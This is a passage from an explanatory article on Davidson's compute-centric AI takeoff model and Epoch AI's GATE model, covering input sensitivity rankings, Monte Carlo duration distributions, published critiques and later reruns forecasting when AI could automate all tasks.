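In the full model, a wider gap also makes companies and governments raise their spending sooner. They do so at wake-up, which happens when AI can do 6% of tasks. The code spaces out the compute requirements for AI that can do less than 20% of tasks in proportion to the gap. With a gap of 4 OOMs, AI that can do 5% of tasks needs 5.4 OOMs less effective compute than AGI, and with a gap of 8, it needs 10.9 OOMs less.

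Davidson compared the model's dates for AGI with those of the biological anchors framework, which leaves out AI's help with research. The model's date was 5 years earlier with a training requirement of 10^33 FLOP and a gap of 3 OOMs, 6 years earlier with 10^36 FLOP and 4 OOMs, and 8 years earlier with 10^39 FLOP and 6 OOMs. Davidson says these differences are very sensitive to the gap, but the scenarios don't isolate its effect because the training requirement changes too. He also concluded that AGI would probably arrive before 2060 unless the training requirement is high and the gap is narrow.

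In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer found the link between a narrow gap and late AGI counterintuitive and recommended pointing it out wherever it might come up, including in the sensitivity analysis. Otherwise, a reader could assume that the aggressive value of every input brings AGI closer.

The link also depends on why someone believes the gap is wide. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need compute-intensive training, as AlphaStar did. This raises the requirement for AGI but not the requirement for 20% of tasks. In the example, the gap grows from 4 OOMs to 6 and the total distance from 10 to 12. Takeoff still lengthens to 4.8 years, but AGI arrives after 16.8 years, 1.6 years later than in the original example. If the evidence instead showed that the easier tasks need less training, AGI would arrive 2.4 years earlier than in the original example.

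Davidson's strongest case for a slow takeoff includes the argument that evidence for a wide gap should raise the estimate of the training requirement, rather than the requirement limiting how wide the gap can be. A wide gap is therefore good evidence for a slow takeoff, but it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive unless we know which end of the gap has moved.

### Turning research into progress

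The parallelisation penalty ranked third. It matters most late in takeoff, when AI adds a lot of research work in a short time. If AI multiplies research input by eight, progress becomes eight times faster with no penalty, 4.3 times faster with a penalty exponent (λ) of 0.7, and only 2.8 times faster with an exponent of 0.5. The penalty also reduces what companies gain by hiring more people after wake-up. It applies to both hardware and software research, which may be why it ranked above the returns to software research.

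Those returns ranked fourth. At the default of 1.25, software efficiency grows by 31% a year after wake-up. Doubling the returns to 2.5 would double this rate and shorten the 7.5-year takeoff to 5.6 years, before counting any help from AI. Once AI does much of the research, higher returns also make each unit of its work more productive.

Software has such a large influence because it accounts for most of the speed in the later part of the model. The slide presentation *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* puts the average speed across the gap at about 1.3 OOMs a year, of which 0.8 comes from better algorithms, 0.3 from more spending and 0.2 from cheaper computation. In the decade before, algorithms contributed about 0.4 OOMs a year out of a total of 1.

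The evidence leaves a wide range for the returns. When considering whether software progress would keep accelerating after AGI, *Takeoff speeds report* estimated them at about 1 from image recognition, about 1.2 from a study of algorithms for a range of computing problems, and about 2 from an older review of progress in several fields. The last figure began as an estimate of 7, which Davidson cut to 2.5 and then to 2, partly because some of the measured progress may have depended on hardware growth. These adjustments matter as much as the data, so the returns' fourth place partly reflects how far Davidson was willing to let them vary.

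### What AI contributes before it can do everything

The next input is how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can readily automate 20% of tasks in the economy, it might have automated 40% of tasks in research. In the simplified version of the model without bottlenecks, research input would then grow by 55% a year at the start of takeoff instead of 40%. According to Davidson, allowing for this possibility shortens the median takeoff in the Monte Carlo analysis from about 4 years to about 3.

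AI research seems to be the easier kind of work to automate, at least the large part of it that consists of writing and testing code. A computer can sometimes check automatically whether code is correct, which gives developers an almost unlimited supply of training data. Benchmarks make progress easy to measure, the work needs little robotics, and AI companies have both the skill and the incentive to rearrange their own jobs. The conclusion isn't obvious, though. The reviewer noted that AI research requires deep understanding and creativity, which would put it among the last tasks that AI learns.

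The bottleneck from unautomated tasks ranked only sixth, although moving ρ from −0.5 to −2 changes possible output eightfold once AI has automated 75% of tasks. The effect on duration is much smaller because most of the time passes while AI can still do only a modest share of tasks.

The short calculation that reproduced the effect of automation can show this too. Let x again be the share of tasks that AI cannot do, falling from 0.8 to 0, and let the speed of progress be the limit with unlimited AI. Takeoff without automation takes 12 years, or 0.8 units of time. With automation, it takes

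∫ x^(1 − 1/ρ) dx, from x = 0 to x = 0.8

which is 0.10 units for ρ = −0.5 and 0.23 units for ρ = −2. In years, these are 1.5 and 3.4. An eightfold difference in output at the 75% point therefore only about doubles the duration. (Both figures are too short as forecasts, since they ignore the growing difficulty of research and the need for equipment.)

The last input is the tradeoff between training and running time. AI with less training can partly make up for it by thinking longer. Davidson cites an OpenAI experiment in which generating 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and choosing the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Near the end of takeoff, the world would have plenty of computation for this. Suppose a company trains AI with 10^34 FLOP, a hundredth of the default requirement, and has enough chips to run 100 billion AGIs. If it uses those chips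 to let its AI think longer, it might get as much work done as 1 billion AGIs.

Davidson thought this trade could cut the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, and possibly more. Including it in the model brings AGI about five years closer in the best-guess scenario. The reviewer read a version with the trade turned off and considered this a serious omission, because the results were so sensitive to the trade and developers would very likely make it. The reviewer's own analysis allowed a saving of up to about 3 OOMs.

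This input can move AGI by five years but ranks only seventh, probably because longer thinking can also help weaker AI. If longer thinking saves 2 OOMs at both ends of takeoff, the gap remains 4 OOMs, and takeoff happens earlier but lasts about as long. If it saves 2 OOMs on AGI alone, the gap halves, and takeoff with human investment alone falls from 7.5 years to 2.5. The second case is probably more accurate near AGI, when computation for running AI is most abundant, but some of the saving will apply at both ends.

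### The inputs that ranked low

Davidson's list leaves out the returns to hardware research, the growth of spending on chips and research, the share of tasks at which wake-up happens, and the computation needed to run AGI, which rarely limits automation in the model.

Hardware research responds slowly because its effect depends on cumulative spending. Davidson calculated that the growth rate of cumulative spending would take about eight years after wake-up to reach 10%, but the default takeoff is over in five. AI's work on chip design can speed this up, but mostly towards the end.

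Investment's low rank is more doubtful, because the model divides investment among several inputs and the test varies them separately. In the calculation with human investment alone, progress after the share of chips stops rising is 92% a year: 31% from software, 22% from spending on chips, and 39% from better hardware. The table shows what happens if spending in an area grows 50% faster, assuming hardware research responds immediately.

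| Spending that grows half again as fast | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|
| None (default) | 7.5 years |
| Chips | 6.7 years |
| Software research | 6.4 years |
| Hardware research | 6.2 years |
| All three | 5.0 years |

Davidson expected these growth rates to rise and fall together, since the same things that lead companies to spend more on chips would also lead them to spend more on research. He therefore gave them a strong correlation in the Monte Carlo analysis. A one-at-a-time test cannot capture this correlation. It shows that no single kind of spending matters very much, but how fast overall AI investment grows could still matter as much as some of the seven inputs on the list.

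### How far to trust the order

The ranking depends partly on how the analysts defined takeoff length. The code sorts inputs by the difference in takeoff length between their conservative and aggressive values, using what Epoch AI calls a "complex definition" of takeoff length. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results from the model, reports five measures of duration, with medians from 2.1 to 4.3 years. Making AI research easier to automate shortens takeoff measured by tasks in the general economy, but it can lengthen takeoff measured by research tasks, because the measured period then starts earlier. A definition that combines the two would understate how much this input matters for each.

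Sorting by a difference in years also favours inputs that can make takeoff very slow. In the slide presentation, takeoff lasts about half a year in the aggressive case, 3 years in the median case and 16 in the conservative case, so the median is about 2.5 years from the fast end and 13 from the slow end. An input that could cut takeoff from 3 years to six months would rank below one that could lengthen it from 3 years to 6. The first input matters more to someone worried about a takeoff too fast to respond to. Sorting by ratio would rank it higher, because it changes the length of takeoff by a factor of six and the other by a factor of two.

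The same slides show how much a one-at-a-time test can miss. The aggressive case combines a gap of 1 OOM with a speed of 2 OOMs a year, and the conservative case combines a gap of 8 OOMs with a speed of 0.5. Widening only the gap, with the speed at its median of 1.3, lengthens takeoff from 0.8 years to 6.2. Lowering only the speed, with the gap at its median of 3.5, lengthens it from 1.8 years to 7. The two effects are almost equal and add up to 10.6 years, but changing both inputs together lengthens takeoff by 15.5 years. Nearly a third of that increase comes from combining a wide gap with a low speed.

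The reviewer's first remedy addresses this problem by averaging each input's effect over the possible values of the others. In the calculation with human investment alone, doubling the returns to software research saves 1.9 years with the default gap but 4.4 years with a gap of 8 orders of magnitude. An average over possible gaps would weight each result by how likely that gap is. Testing pairs of inputs in the same way would reveal interactions like the one between the gap and the speed.

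One-at-a-time tests can also create combinations that the modeller would reject. For example, one test could combine a gap of 8 OOMs, the top of Davidson's plausible range, with the default training requirement of 10^36 FLOP. Under the model's rule for spacing out the requirements, the largest training run of mid-2022 would then already have produced AI that could do about 2% of the tasks in the economy. Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis discards any draw in which existing AI can readily automate more than 1%. The one-at-a-time test doesn't apply this filter, so its conservative end may include years of takeoff that Davidson considered impossible.

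The reviewer also requested correlations across Monte Carlo runs. Low training requirements tend to come with smaller FLOP gaps, so the requirement's correlation would include some of the gap's effect. These correlations might therefore support ranking the requirement first better than the published test does. The reviewer, who called the FLOP gap "probably the most important input", could also be right, because the two rankings would measure different things. A forecaster who learned that AGI needs little training would also learn something about the gap and the room to raise spending. But if someone changed each input in the model separately, the gap could still have the larger effect.

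The reviewer wrote before publication, but the published ranking still varied one input at a time. Davidson did partly apply the remedies to the training requirement. He plotted takeoff duration against the difficulty of developing AGI across the Monte Carlo runs, which shows their association but gives no coefficient. The rerun with a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP shows the effect of lowering that input while all the others vary. The code also includes nine scenarios that combine short, medium and long timelines with conservative, best-guess and aggressive values of the other inputs. These can reveal some interactions, but only between whole groups of inputs.

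None of the analyses that Epoch AI lists for the model averages the effect of every input, tests inputs in pairs, or reports how inputs correlate with takeoff duration. METR's later averaging test used a different model and measured an arrival date rather than takeoff duration. Epoch AI called its own ranking "superficial". It described the Monte Carlo results as especially important and invited people experienced in optimising large Monte Carlo analyses to get in touch.

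## The 2023 Monte Carlo analysis and the width of its results

In the Monte Carlo analysis of the Full Takeoff Model, the median takeoff, from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks in the general economy, lasts 2.9 years. The middle 80% of takeoffs last between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

### How the analysis draws its inputs

Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times. For almost every input, Davidson supplied a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, the distribution is log-uniform.

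Suppose the three values for the FLOP gap are 8, 4 and 1 OOMs, with 4 as the best guess. Half of the draws are spread evenly from 4 to 8 OOMs and half from 1 to 4. A tenth of them fall below 1.6 OOMs and a tenth above 7.2. The best guess is always the median, even if it lies closer to one end of the range. But values near the best guess get no extra weight, so a gap between 7 and 8 OOMs is as likely as one between 4 and 5.

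The AGI training requirement is the exception, because its values come from Cotra's biological anchors distribution, shifted up by one order of magnitude. Davidson also reduced the probability that training takes more computation than evolution used, from 10% to 4%.

Davidson built three main correlations into the analysis. The growth rates of different kinds of AI investment are strongly correlated. The training requirement has a medium correlation with the gap, because if AGI needs a kind of training that uses a very large amount of compute, AI could probably automate the first 20% of tasks with much less. Low requirements also tend to come with faster growth in investment, because investment then starts from a lower base.

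Some draws implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which contradicted what AI could do at the time. For these draws, the program kept the training requirement and drew the other inputs again. This cut the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

The model spaces out its requirements so that AI that can do 1% of tasks needs less effective compute than AGI by about 1.5 times the gap, measured in OOMs. This sets a rough limit on the gaps that pass the check. The largest training run of mid-2022 was 11.5 OOMs short of a requirement of 10^36 FLOP, so the limit for that requirement is 7.8 OOMs. For a requirement of 10^31 FLOP, the run was only 6.5 OOMs short, and the limit is 4.4 OOMs.

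Davidson did not resample the training requirement because Cotra's distribution already accounted for transformative AI not seeming close. Adjusting it again would have counted the same evidence twice. Discarding the whole draw after each failed check would also have removed many runs with narrow gaps and fast takeoffs, because low requirements fail the check more often than high ones.

### The range of durations

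| Tasks | Median training requirement | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 90th ÷ 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General economy | 10^36 FLOP | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 | 16 |
| General economy | 10^31 FLOP | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 12 |
| AI research | 10^36 FLOP | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 | 9 |
| AI research | 10^31 FLOP | 1.7 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 5 |

(Durations are in years, from 20% to 100% of the stated tasks, for runs that reach full automation by 2100. AI research includes both software and hardware.)

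For tasks in the general economy, the 1st and 99th percentiles of takeoff length are 0.3 and 28 years. *Monte Carlo analysis* reports a mean of 5.1 years, which is higher than the median because of a small number of very long takeoffs. The median depends on the version of the analysis, and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives it as 3.6 years.

Takeoff takes longer for research tasks than for tasks in the economy because AI reaches the starting point of 20% automation earlier. In the median results, AI can automate 20% of research tasks by late 2036 and 20% of tasks in the economy by early 2038, but it can automate all research tasks only a few months before it can automate everything else. The earlier start doubles the 10th percentile of takeoff length, where takeoff is fast, but raises the 90th by only 17%.

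With the lower training requirement, long research takeoffs get much shorter, but the 10th percentile hardly changes. One possible reason is that AGI then arrives when the world has fewer chips to run it on. Davidson thinks that if AGI took less than 10^28 FLOP to train, there might not be enough copies of it to speed up research much.

In the median result, most of the acceleration comes shortly before full automation. Ten years before full automation, software efficiency doubles every 2.9 years. Two years before, it doubles every 1.2 years, and one year before, it doubles about every ten weeks. Over the same period, the doubling time of world output falls from 21 years to 2.4 years and then to 0.7 years. Davidson considers these growth rates too high because the model leaves out delays in putting AI to use.

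In 74% of runs, takeoff is slow by the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition, which requires world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Someone who expects a slow takeoff in this sense could still expect AI to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them in three years.

### Why the median is below five years

With every input at its best guess, the same takeoff lasts about 5 years. Resampling explains part of the difference, because it narrows the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, which shortens takeoff to about 4 years. The remaining year comes from letting AI research be easier to automate than the wider economy.

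The first of these reductions relies on the judgment that the AI of 2022 could not have automated more than 1% of the economy with a year's effort. If that judgment is wrong, the resampling removed wide gaps that it should have kept.

### Takeoffs of under one year and over ten

About 15% of runs have takeoffs of less than a year, based on interpolation between the published percentiles. With a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP, the share is about 30%. The report for Open Philanthropy attributes these short takeoffs mostly to a small gap combined with plenty of room to raise the largest training run's share of the world's chips. The other main cause is that AI may already have automated much of AI research when takeoff begins.

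For a takeoff to last less than a year, effective compute must cross the whole gap within that year. In a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson expects the effective compute of training runs to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. Fivefold growth covers 0.7 orders of magnitude in a year and hundredfold growth covers 2, so a takeoff of under a year needs a gap of about 2 orders of magnitude or less, unless growth is even faster.

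Automated research makes such growth more likely. Davidson estimates that AI research goes about 1.3 times as fast if AI has automated 20% of it by the start of takeoff, and about 1.8 times as fast if AI has automated 40%. He gives a 15% chance that the speedup is smaller than 1.3 times and a 30% chance that it is larger than 1.8 times.

In about 15% of runs, takeoff lasts more than ten years. Davidson found it hard to get such long takeoffs from the model unless AGI would take at least 10^38 FLOP to train. AI that can automate 20% of tasks already needs far more effective compute than the systems of 2022 had, and progress during takeoff is fast, so AGI must be very hard to train if takeoff lasts more than ten years. With the median requirement at 10^31 FLOP, the share of takeoffs that last this long falls to about 6%.

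### What stretches and cuts the tails

The correlations make both very short and very long takeoffs more common. A run with a low training requirement is also likely to have a narrow gap and fast-growing investment, all of which shorten takeoff. The range of results in the earlier two-input example widened at both ends for the same reason.

Correlation between the kinds of investment also widens the results. If spending on chips, software research and hardware research varied independently, fast growth in one would often offset slow growth in another. The standard deviation of the sum of three equal contributions is 1.7 times that of each one if they are independent, and 3 times if they always move together. Davidson thinks he set the correlations too high, which would make the tails too long.

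The limits on each input shorten the tails of the results. Every input except the training requirement must fall between its conservative and aggressive values, although the true value might not. If there are ten independent inputs and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, there is a 65% chance that at least one true value lies outside its range. Davidson mentions both this problem and the excessive correlations but does not say which has the larger effect.

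The percentiles include only the 89% of runs that reach full automation before 2100. This cutoff mainly affects long takeoffs. In a tenth of all runs, AI cannot automate 20% of tasks until after 2088, so these runs count only if takeoff then lasts less than about 12 years.

If every excluded run had a longer takeoff than all the others, including them would raise the median from 2.9 years to about 3.5 and the 90th percentile from 12.5 years to more than 28. These are the largest increases possible, and the real ones are probably smaller. A narrow gap delays AGI, so some of the excluded runs may have short takeoffs that start very late.

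### Davidson's own probabilities

Davidson did not adopt the model's distribution as his own. He adjusted it by eye for things that the model leaves out, and the result is considerably wider:

| Percentile | Economy, model | Economy, Davidson | AI research, model | AI research, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
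| 80th | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

(Durations are in years, from 20% to 100% of the stated tasks.)

For tasks in the general economy, the 90th percentile is now 67 times the 10th, compared with 16 times in the model. One of Davidson's two main changes was to add about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff of under a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. The model assumes that capabilities rise continuously with research and compute, so it can only approximate a jump with a very narrow gap. Davidson assigned a probability of about 6% to a jump near human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress.

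He also made takeoff about 30% longer overall, because the model doesn't include the time companies need to put AI to use in research, move people to other work and gather training data. He made no allowance for an unusually large effort to slow down because of the risks.

These two changes, lengthening every takeoff by 30% and moving a tenth of the probability to durations of under a year, account for most of the new distribution. They give a median of about 3.2 years and an 80th percentile of about 9, close to Davidson's figures, but a 90th percentile of about 15, whereas Davidson chose 20. He called his probabilities "massively in flux", so the extra five years may just be a general allowance for error.

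Davidson gave about a 40% probability to a takeoff of more than five years, mainly because some tasks might be far easier for AI than others. Technology may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, without coming close to automating everything. AI also took decades to go from beginner to champion level in chess, Go and draughts. But investment in those games grew more slowly, AI did not speed up the research, and the range from amateur to champion is wider than the range among people who play for a living.

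Davidson's own probabilities depend on the training requirement as much as the model's do. With a median requirement of 10^36 FLOP, he gave about 25% to a takeoff of under a year and 50% to one of under three years. With a median of 10^31 FLOP, those probabilities rose to 40% and 70%.

### Objections to the distributions

One published criticism is that, under the rule for spacing out the training requirements, a wider gap also spreads out the requirements below 20% of tasks.

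Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more training than expected, but that the first 20% are no harder than before. The AGI requirement rises from 10^36 FLOP to 10^39, while the requirement for 20% of tasks stays at 10^32, so the gap between them grows from 4 orders of magnitude to 7. But the requirement for 6% of tasks, the wake-up point, falls tenfold. Wake-up comes 2.4 years sooner, even though the forecaster learned nothing about easy tasks.

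The critic rewrote the rule so that the requirements below 20% no longer depended on the gap, which lengthened takeoff in the same example from 8.6 years to 11. When the critic instead assumed that an algorithmic trick would close almost the whole gap, the two rules gave takeoffs within about a month of each other. This suggests that the choice of rule matters mostly for long takeoffs.

However, the new rule also changed the requirement for half of all tasks. With a gap of 7 OOMs, this requirement is about 50 times higher than under Davidson's rule, so AI helps less during takeoff itself. Much of the extra 2.4 years may come from this change rather than the one the critic wanted to test.

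Davidson replied that if tasks are close together in difficulty above the 20% level, we should also expect them to be closer together below it. This is reasonable as a general tendency, but it does not justify a fixed ratio. Davidson thought the distance from 1% to 20% of tasks is at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, but the rule in the code makes it less than half as large.

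The choice of rule also changes which draws are kept in resampling. With a requirement of 10^36 FLOP, Davidson's rule allows gaps of up to 7.8 OOMs. If the two distances were equal, as his stated view allows, the limit would be about 5.8 OOMs, which would make takeoffs shorter. The critic's rule would raise the limit to about 9.6 OOMs, above anything Davidson considered plausible. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt the published percentiles, especially the high ones, but it does not show that they are too low.

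The same critic argued that the distribution leaves out some plausible futures. In one, AI automates the easy tasks, but progress then stalls because there is too little high-quality data for the rest, and disappointed investors cut spending. Takeoff could then last decades even if AGI needed only a moderate amount of computation. No draw of the inputs can produce this, because the model has no input for data and no investment slump of this kind. Davidson acknowledges that leaving out data could make the simulated takeoff too fast or too slow, depending on how quickly developers can get more data.

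A single cause could also affect several inputs. For example, if AI is hard to fit into existing work, the gap may be wide and the remaining human tasks may hold back research more. Davidson's list of the most important correlations does not link these two inputs. A positive correlation would lengthen the slow tail, because wide gaps would more often occur with severe bottlenecks.

Other critics questioned the use of growth equations with little empirical support. Davidson replied that the equations match past trends as long as research input grows at its past rate, while simply extending the trends would fail if AI made research input grow much faster. He added that he had used wide ranges for the returns to research in the Monte Carlo analysis in case the historical relationship breaks down. Wide ranges cover returns that are higher or lower than in the past, but not a future in which a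 different equation relates research input to progress.

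## Other inputs and the GATE model, 2023 to 2025

The default scenario of the Full Takeoff Model reaches full automation in about 2040. Forecasters who reran it with their own inputs got dates from 2026 to 2045. Most of them reported when AI would reach full automation and said less about how long takeoff would last.

### A short forecast from 2023

In one early rerun, a forecaster lowered the AGI training requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 3 × 10^29, narrowed the FLOP gap from 4 OOMs to 2, and doubled the returns to software research to 2.5, the original estimate from the image-recognition data. In this run, AI could do 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress became explosive in mid-2028. By interpolation, AI passed 20% in about 2025, so takeoff from 20% to 100% of research tasks lasted roughly three years.

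Most of the change in dates must come from the lower training requirement, which cut the distance between the largest training run of mid-2022 and AGI from 11.5 orders of magnitude to 5. The forecaster gave no separate results for the three changes, but in the default scenario the higher returns bring AGI forward by only about three years, and a narrower gap delays it. The lower requirement therefore accounts for at least nine of the twelve years.

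The lower requirement makes little sense without the narrower gap, though the forecaster called that gap optional. With a gap of 4 OOMs, the model requires about 10^24 FLOP to automate 5% of tasks. The largest training run as of mid-2022 had already used more than twice that, and nobody thought AI could readily automate 5% of the economy. A gap of 2 OOMs raises the requirement to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

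A low training requirement also makes it harder to find enough chips to run AGI. By default, training AGI takes about 10^13 times as much computation as running one copy for a working year, so the computation from one training run could support about 10 trillion AGIs for a year. If training takes only 3 × 10^29 FLOP and running each copy takes as much computation as before, that number falls to about 3 million.

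### An update with newer data

A 2025 update of the model's inputs made two changes. The first was to the growth of effective compute in the largest training runs. According to recent data, this compute was growing about 12-fold a year, with a factor of 4 to 5 from physical computation and a factor of 3 from algorithms. The original model had assumed 2.5-fold growth in total.

The second change was to the training requirement. The update estimated that the best AI of late 2024, trained with about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's figures put about 6 orders of magnitude of effective FLOP between AI that can do 1% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Extrapolating from 2.5% on that scale gave a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP for AI that can do all of them.

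| Inputs changed | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth of computation and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The author attributed about half of the total change to faster growth. This is true if faster growth comes first, when it saves more than five years. If the lower requirement comes first, faster growth saves only three or four years, because less growth is then needed. The lower requirement saves eight years if it comes first and about six if it comes second, so it accounts for somewhat more of the total change.

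AI's own research contributed much less. Going from 10^27 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP is an increase of 5.3 orders of magnitude, which would take just under five years at 12-fold annual growth without any help from AI. Full automation would then arrive in late 2029, only about a year later than in the model.

In the update's central scenario, AI can do 20% of research tasks by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028, so takeoff lasts about two years. The aggressive scenario reaches full automation in 2026 and the conservative one in about 2035, but both change several inputs at once, so they don't show which input mattered most. In a separate test of one input, raising the growth of semiconductor spending after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year made only four months' difference, which agrees with the low rank of chip spending in Davidson's test.

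The 2.5% estimate is a judgment, but the result doesn't depend much on it. Starting from 1% would raise the requirement to about 5 × 10^32 FLOP, which takes four or five more months to reach. A more serious problem is that the 2.5% refers to AI research, while the 6 OOMs refer to tasks in the general economy. If the easier research tasks need less computation than the easier tasks elsewhere, as Davidson expected, the gap between 2.5% and 100% of research is larger than the update assumed.

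The update also had to match a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. It kept the returns to software research at 1.25 and assumed that research input grew 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. Keeping Davidson's input growth of 20% a year would instead require returns of about 6. With those higher returns, AI's own research would speed up progress much more, making takeoff shorter.

### Arguments for slower results

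A critic of Davidson's report gave five arguments for later dates but tested only one in the model. Changing the exponent for the parallelisation penalty from 0.7 to 0.1 moved full automation from 2040 to 2045. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling research effort raises the pace of progress by 7%, compared with 62% at 0.7. The delay is only five years, probably because spending on chips and training keeps growing regardless of the penalty. Another user found a delay of three years with different settings, and two years with the aggressive settings.

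The critic pointed out that the machine-learning study cited for this input estimated exponents of 0.02 to 0.13. But if AI writes code for the same group of researchers and each works twice as fast, there is no extra duplication, so the penalty shouldn't apply. This reply is convincing for AI assistants but weaker for millions of AI copies working in parallel, since they could duplicate one another's experiments.

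The critic's argument about economic growth is the most relevant to takeoff duration. The critic argued that a company can profit from replacing staff with AI that performs worse. Suppose a trader earns a bank $150,000 a year and is paid $100,000, while a trading program earns $140,000 and costs almost nothing. The bank would make more profit with the program. Cheap, inferior AI could therefore take over the first 20% of tasks early, while safety-critical work waits for much better systems. In the FTM, this would mean a wider gap and a longer takeoff. The critic also expected many displaced workers to end up in less productive jobs, which would leave less money to invest in AI.

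A third argument was that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could destroy the factories that make the most advanced chips, and that other manufacturers would need about 20 months to catch up. A forecasting site gave a 40% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035, which implies an average delay of eight months. An invasion would lengthen takeoff only if it happened during takeoff or shortly before it. The FTM has no input for a sudden shock like this, so its Monte Carlo analysis leaves out the risk.

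The critic's last two arguments were that good training data would run short and that AI built with 2020 algorithms could not apply what it had learned to unfamiliar situations. Evidence for the second included a set of abstract puzzles on which GPT-4 scored 33% and people scored 91%. Those scores are a poor guide to any lasting limit, because by November 2024 newer systems were matching the scores of human researchers who spent about four hours on machine-learning problems.

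### How GATE chooses investment

In all of these reruns of the FTM, investment follows a schedule that Davidson set in advance. Epoch AI's next model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), instead calculates investment from its expected returns. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) keeps effective compute, the training requirement and the FLOP gap from Davidson's framework, along with the assumption that tasks AI cannot do hold back the rest of the economy.

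In the GATE model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output each year among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner also divides computation between training AI and running it. These choices are made to maximise the value of all future consumption, discounted by 5% a year. The program starts from trial values for every decision over about 160 years and adjusts the whole plan until it finds no further improvement.

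The planner knows from the first year how much automation will eventually pay, so GATE has no wake-up point and investment jumps at the start. In a follow-up, Epoch AI reported that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. The figure is this high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would capture much of this under full automation. A sceptical podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, singled out another result of the default scenario, 23% growth in world output in 2027.

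The main brake on this investment is the cost of expanding chip production quickly. If x is the amount of computing capacity added in a year, as a fraction of the existing stock, GATE's equation multiplies the normal price by

[(1 + a·x)^χ − 1] / (χ·a·x)

where a is the time it takes to expand production without much extra cost (2 years by default) and χ sets how steeply costs rise (4 by default). Adding half of the existing stock in a year costs 3.75 times the normal price, and adding as much as already exists costs 10 times.

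Two optional settings make the planner invest less. One adds uncertainty about whether automation will stop before it reaches 100%. The other makes research look less profitable than it is, to reflect that a company captures only part of the benefit of the research it pays for.

GATE's equation for software research uses money instead of researchers:

growth rate of software efficiency = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

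Here S is software efficiency, I is yearly research spending and θ is a constant. With the default λ of 0.14, doubling spending raises the pace of progress by only 10%, and cutting spending to an eighth would at first slow progress by about 25%. The long-run returns, λ/φ, are 0.44, compared with 1.25 in the FTM.

The 0.44 comes from adjusting only one of the two exponents. The paper's estimates for human researchers, λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.32, give returns of 1.25. The paper then multiplies λ by 0.35, because doubling a research budget less than doubles the useful work, but leaves φ unchanged. GATE also has no separate term for research done by AI. AI speeds up research only by enlarging the economy that pays for it, so the model omits the direct feedback loop that shortens takeoff in the FTM.

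### Which inputs matter in GATE

The *GATE* paper does not rank inputs or give a distribution of takeoff durations. It states that the speed of automation is "primarily governed" by the FLOP gap, but this follows from how the model defines automation, not from a published test. GATE assumes that AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and spreads the other 90% evenly across the gap. With the default gap of about 6 orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI do about another 15% of tasks.

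The paper's equations and ranges allow a rough one-at-a-time comparison:

| Input | Default | Range | Effect of moving from one end of the range to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 | Distance from the largest run at the start: 7.3 to 15.3 OOMs |
| FLOP gap, as a share of that distance | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Gap: 4.3 to 8.6 OOMs |
| Steepness of chip costs (χ) | 4 | 3 to 5 | Price of adding 100% of the chip stock in a year: 4.3 to 24 times normal |
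| Substitution between tasks (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Largest rise in output from automating half of tasks, with capital fixed: 1.7-fold to 15-fold |
| Limit on software efficiency | 10^4 | 50 to 10^8 | Most that algorithms can contribute: 1.7 to 8 OOMs |

The table doesn't rank the inputs because their effects have different units. But the training requirement can change the gap almost as much as the gap's own setting can. GATE defines the gap as a share of the distance to AGI, so raising only the requirement from its lowest to its highest value widens the gap from 4 OOMs to 8.4. The FTM's one-at-a-time test, by contrast, held the gap fixed.

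By default, running AI for longer can replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training for easy and hard tasks alike, so it leaves the gap unchanged. But if a task needs 10 times as much training as the largest training run provided, AI needs 100 times as much computation to do it.

The paper found that whether workers displaced by AI move to other tasks has only modest effects on growth. By default they move to the remaining tasks at once, and in the alternative they never work again. If AI can do half of all tasks in unlimited amounts and the capital stock stays fixed, output under GATE's production function rises about threefold when displaced workers move and twofold when they do not.

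Even if algorithms reach GATE's default limit on software efficiency, training AGI still takes 10^32.5 physical operations, or 10^30 after the largest possible trade for running time. The paper cites research in which delays in moving data between chips severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP, but GATE leaves out this constraint. Including it could considerably slow the later part of takeoff under the default inputs.

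### Warnings and reviews

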